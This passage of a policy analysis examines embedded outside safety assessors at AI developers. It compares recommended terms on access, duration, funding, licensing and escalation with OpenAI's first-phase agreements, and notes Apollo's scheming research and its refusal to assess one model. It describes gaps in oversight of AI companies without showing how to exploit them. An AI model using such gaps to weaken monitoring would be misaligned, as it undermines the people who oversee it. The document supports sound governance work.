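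Charnock and colleagues deal with embedded assessment more specifically. They set out seven questions that a developer and an assessor must settle, and give a recommendation on each.

| Question | Recommendation | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | The monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and alignment | Alignment and some safeguards |
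| How do they get information? | The same access as employees who do similar work | Selected systems and records, approved contacts and no Slack |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| When do they assess the company? | All year, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | At times agreed with OpenAI |
| What terms apply? | Advance agreement on access, security, independence and legal protection | A separate agreement with each assessor |
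| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months | Different publications from each assessor |
| Where do serious concerns go? | To a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body | To a process for oversight and resolving disputes |

The largest gap is in access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators anything they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers share that reason with them. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These are legitimate grounds, but almost anything inside an AI company could count as intellectual property. A published count of refused requests, with the ground for each, would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI was using these grounds too freely.

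Charnock and colleagues accept that assessors with employee-like access may come across trade secrets by accident, and that answering their questions takes staff away from other work. They suggest supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before they join a competitor. Similar measures already protect confidential information during inspections of banks and nuclear plants.

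### Money and independence

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies it assesses. It can afford this because donors have promised it about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. Few other organisations could raise that much, and even METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, just as companies pay the auditors who review their finances. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor who published an unfavourable report would lose business. A large consultancy can better afford to lose one client than a small assessor can, but it may also hope to sell that client other services.

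Goodfire's position is even less clear. OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to The Information, as cited by thezvi. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. That work may be very useful for safety, but it doesn't seem to be outside assessment.

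Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop a developer from choosing whichever assessor asks for the least. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and waiting periods, but its terms differ between assessors. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team. Security vetting could justify some refusals, but a company could also use this power to keep out a critic.

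Another solution is for governments to license the assessors. Fathom, a policy non-profit, has promoted a system of licensed "independent verification organizations" since 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, assessors could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". In September California's governor signed two bills on such organisations, one of which creates a state register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also includes the idea. OpenAI supports that provision, and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the California bills. Licensing would let the government remove a careless assessor, but it would not alone change who pays the assessors.

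### Whether an assessor can delay a release

None of the terms in these accounts lets an assessor delay or stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after it announced the agreements, so the new assessments could hardly have influenced that decision. OpenAI's principles do let the company delay an assessor's publication while it fixes problems.

An assessor can refuse to endorse a model. In Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past work, the February 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.6 reads "We declined to provide any formal assessment". Anthropic released the model anyway. A refusal may warn customers and regulators, but it does not oblige the developer to delay the release.

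Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt. As embedded assessments mature, evaluators could take the most serious concerns to a government body if the company's own procedures had failed. At each stage, someone other than the evaluator would decide whether to act on the concerns.

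This is probably the right division of labour. METR and Apollo answer to their boards and funders, not to voters, and the power to block products worth billions of dollars would expose them to pressure and lawsuits. An assessor can still be influential without that power, as Bovens says of an ombudsman who prompts a parliament to act. But the arrangement only works if somebody with authority receives the findings in time, and Illinois's yearly audits may not ensure that.

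A developer could promise not to release a model until its assessors had reported and its board had answered them in writing. The board could still approve the release, but it could not later claim not to have known about a problem they had reported. This would also meet part of what Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for, because outsiders could see whether an objection had ever changed a decision.

### The case for a limited first phase

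Critics mainly object that the November agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Korbak called "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Thezvi points out that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning the earlier, much stronger pledge. He also objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the main purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators.

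Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but assessors' own descriptions of the terms they work under support much of the criticism.

OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded assessment and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging safety claims. Thezvi and Nathan Calvin both criticize the narrow scope of the assessments. Thezvi still thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable investigations, and did so voluntarily. Calvin considers the collaborations reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

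The Hugging Face investigation gives some support to this view. The time on site grew from two days to six, and the number of transcripts from about 285 to roughly 1,300, because METR could explain exactly what was missing. Assessors may likewise learn from a first visit what to request on the next. Starting small also makes sense for organisations with a few dozen employees, which could easily be overwhelmed by the records of a company like OpenAI.

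These are good reasons to limit the number of topics and the length of the first visits. They do not explain why an employee should need OpenAI's involvement to talk to Apollo, or why no assessor can read any relevant Slack messages. OpenAI has a fair interest in keeping unrelated conversations private, but it could let assessors search the channels of the teams they are studying while keeping a record of any messages it withholds.

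OpenAI's next agreements with outside assessors will show whether it is willing to give them more access. The scope of METR's assessment of monitoring has not yet been agreed. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027. Transluce would then get deeper access to the alignment tests and information on how their results affect release decisions.
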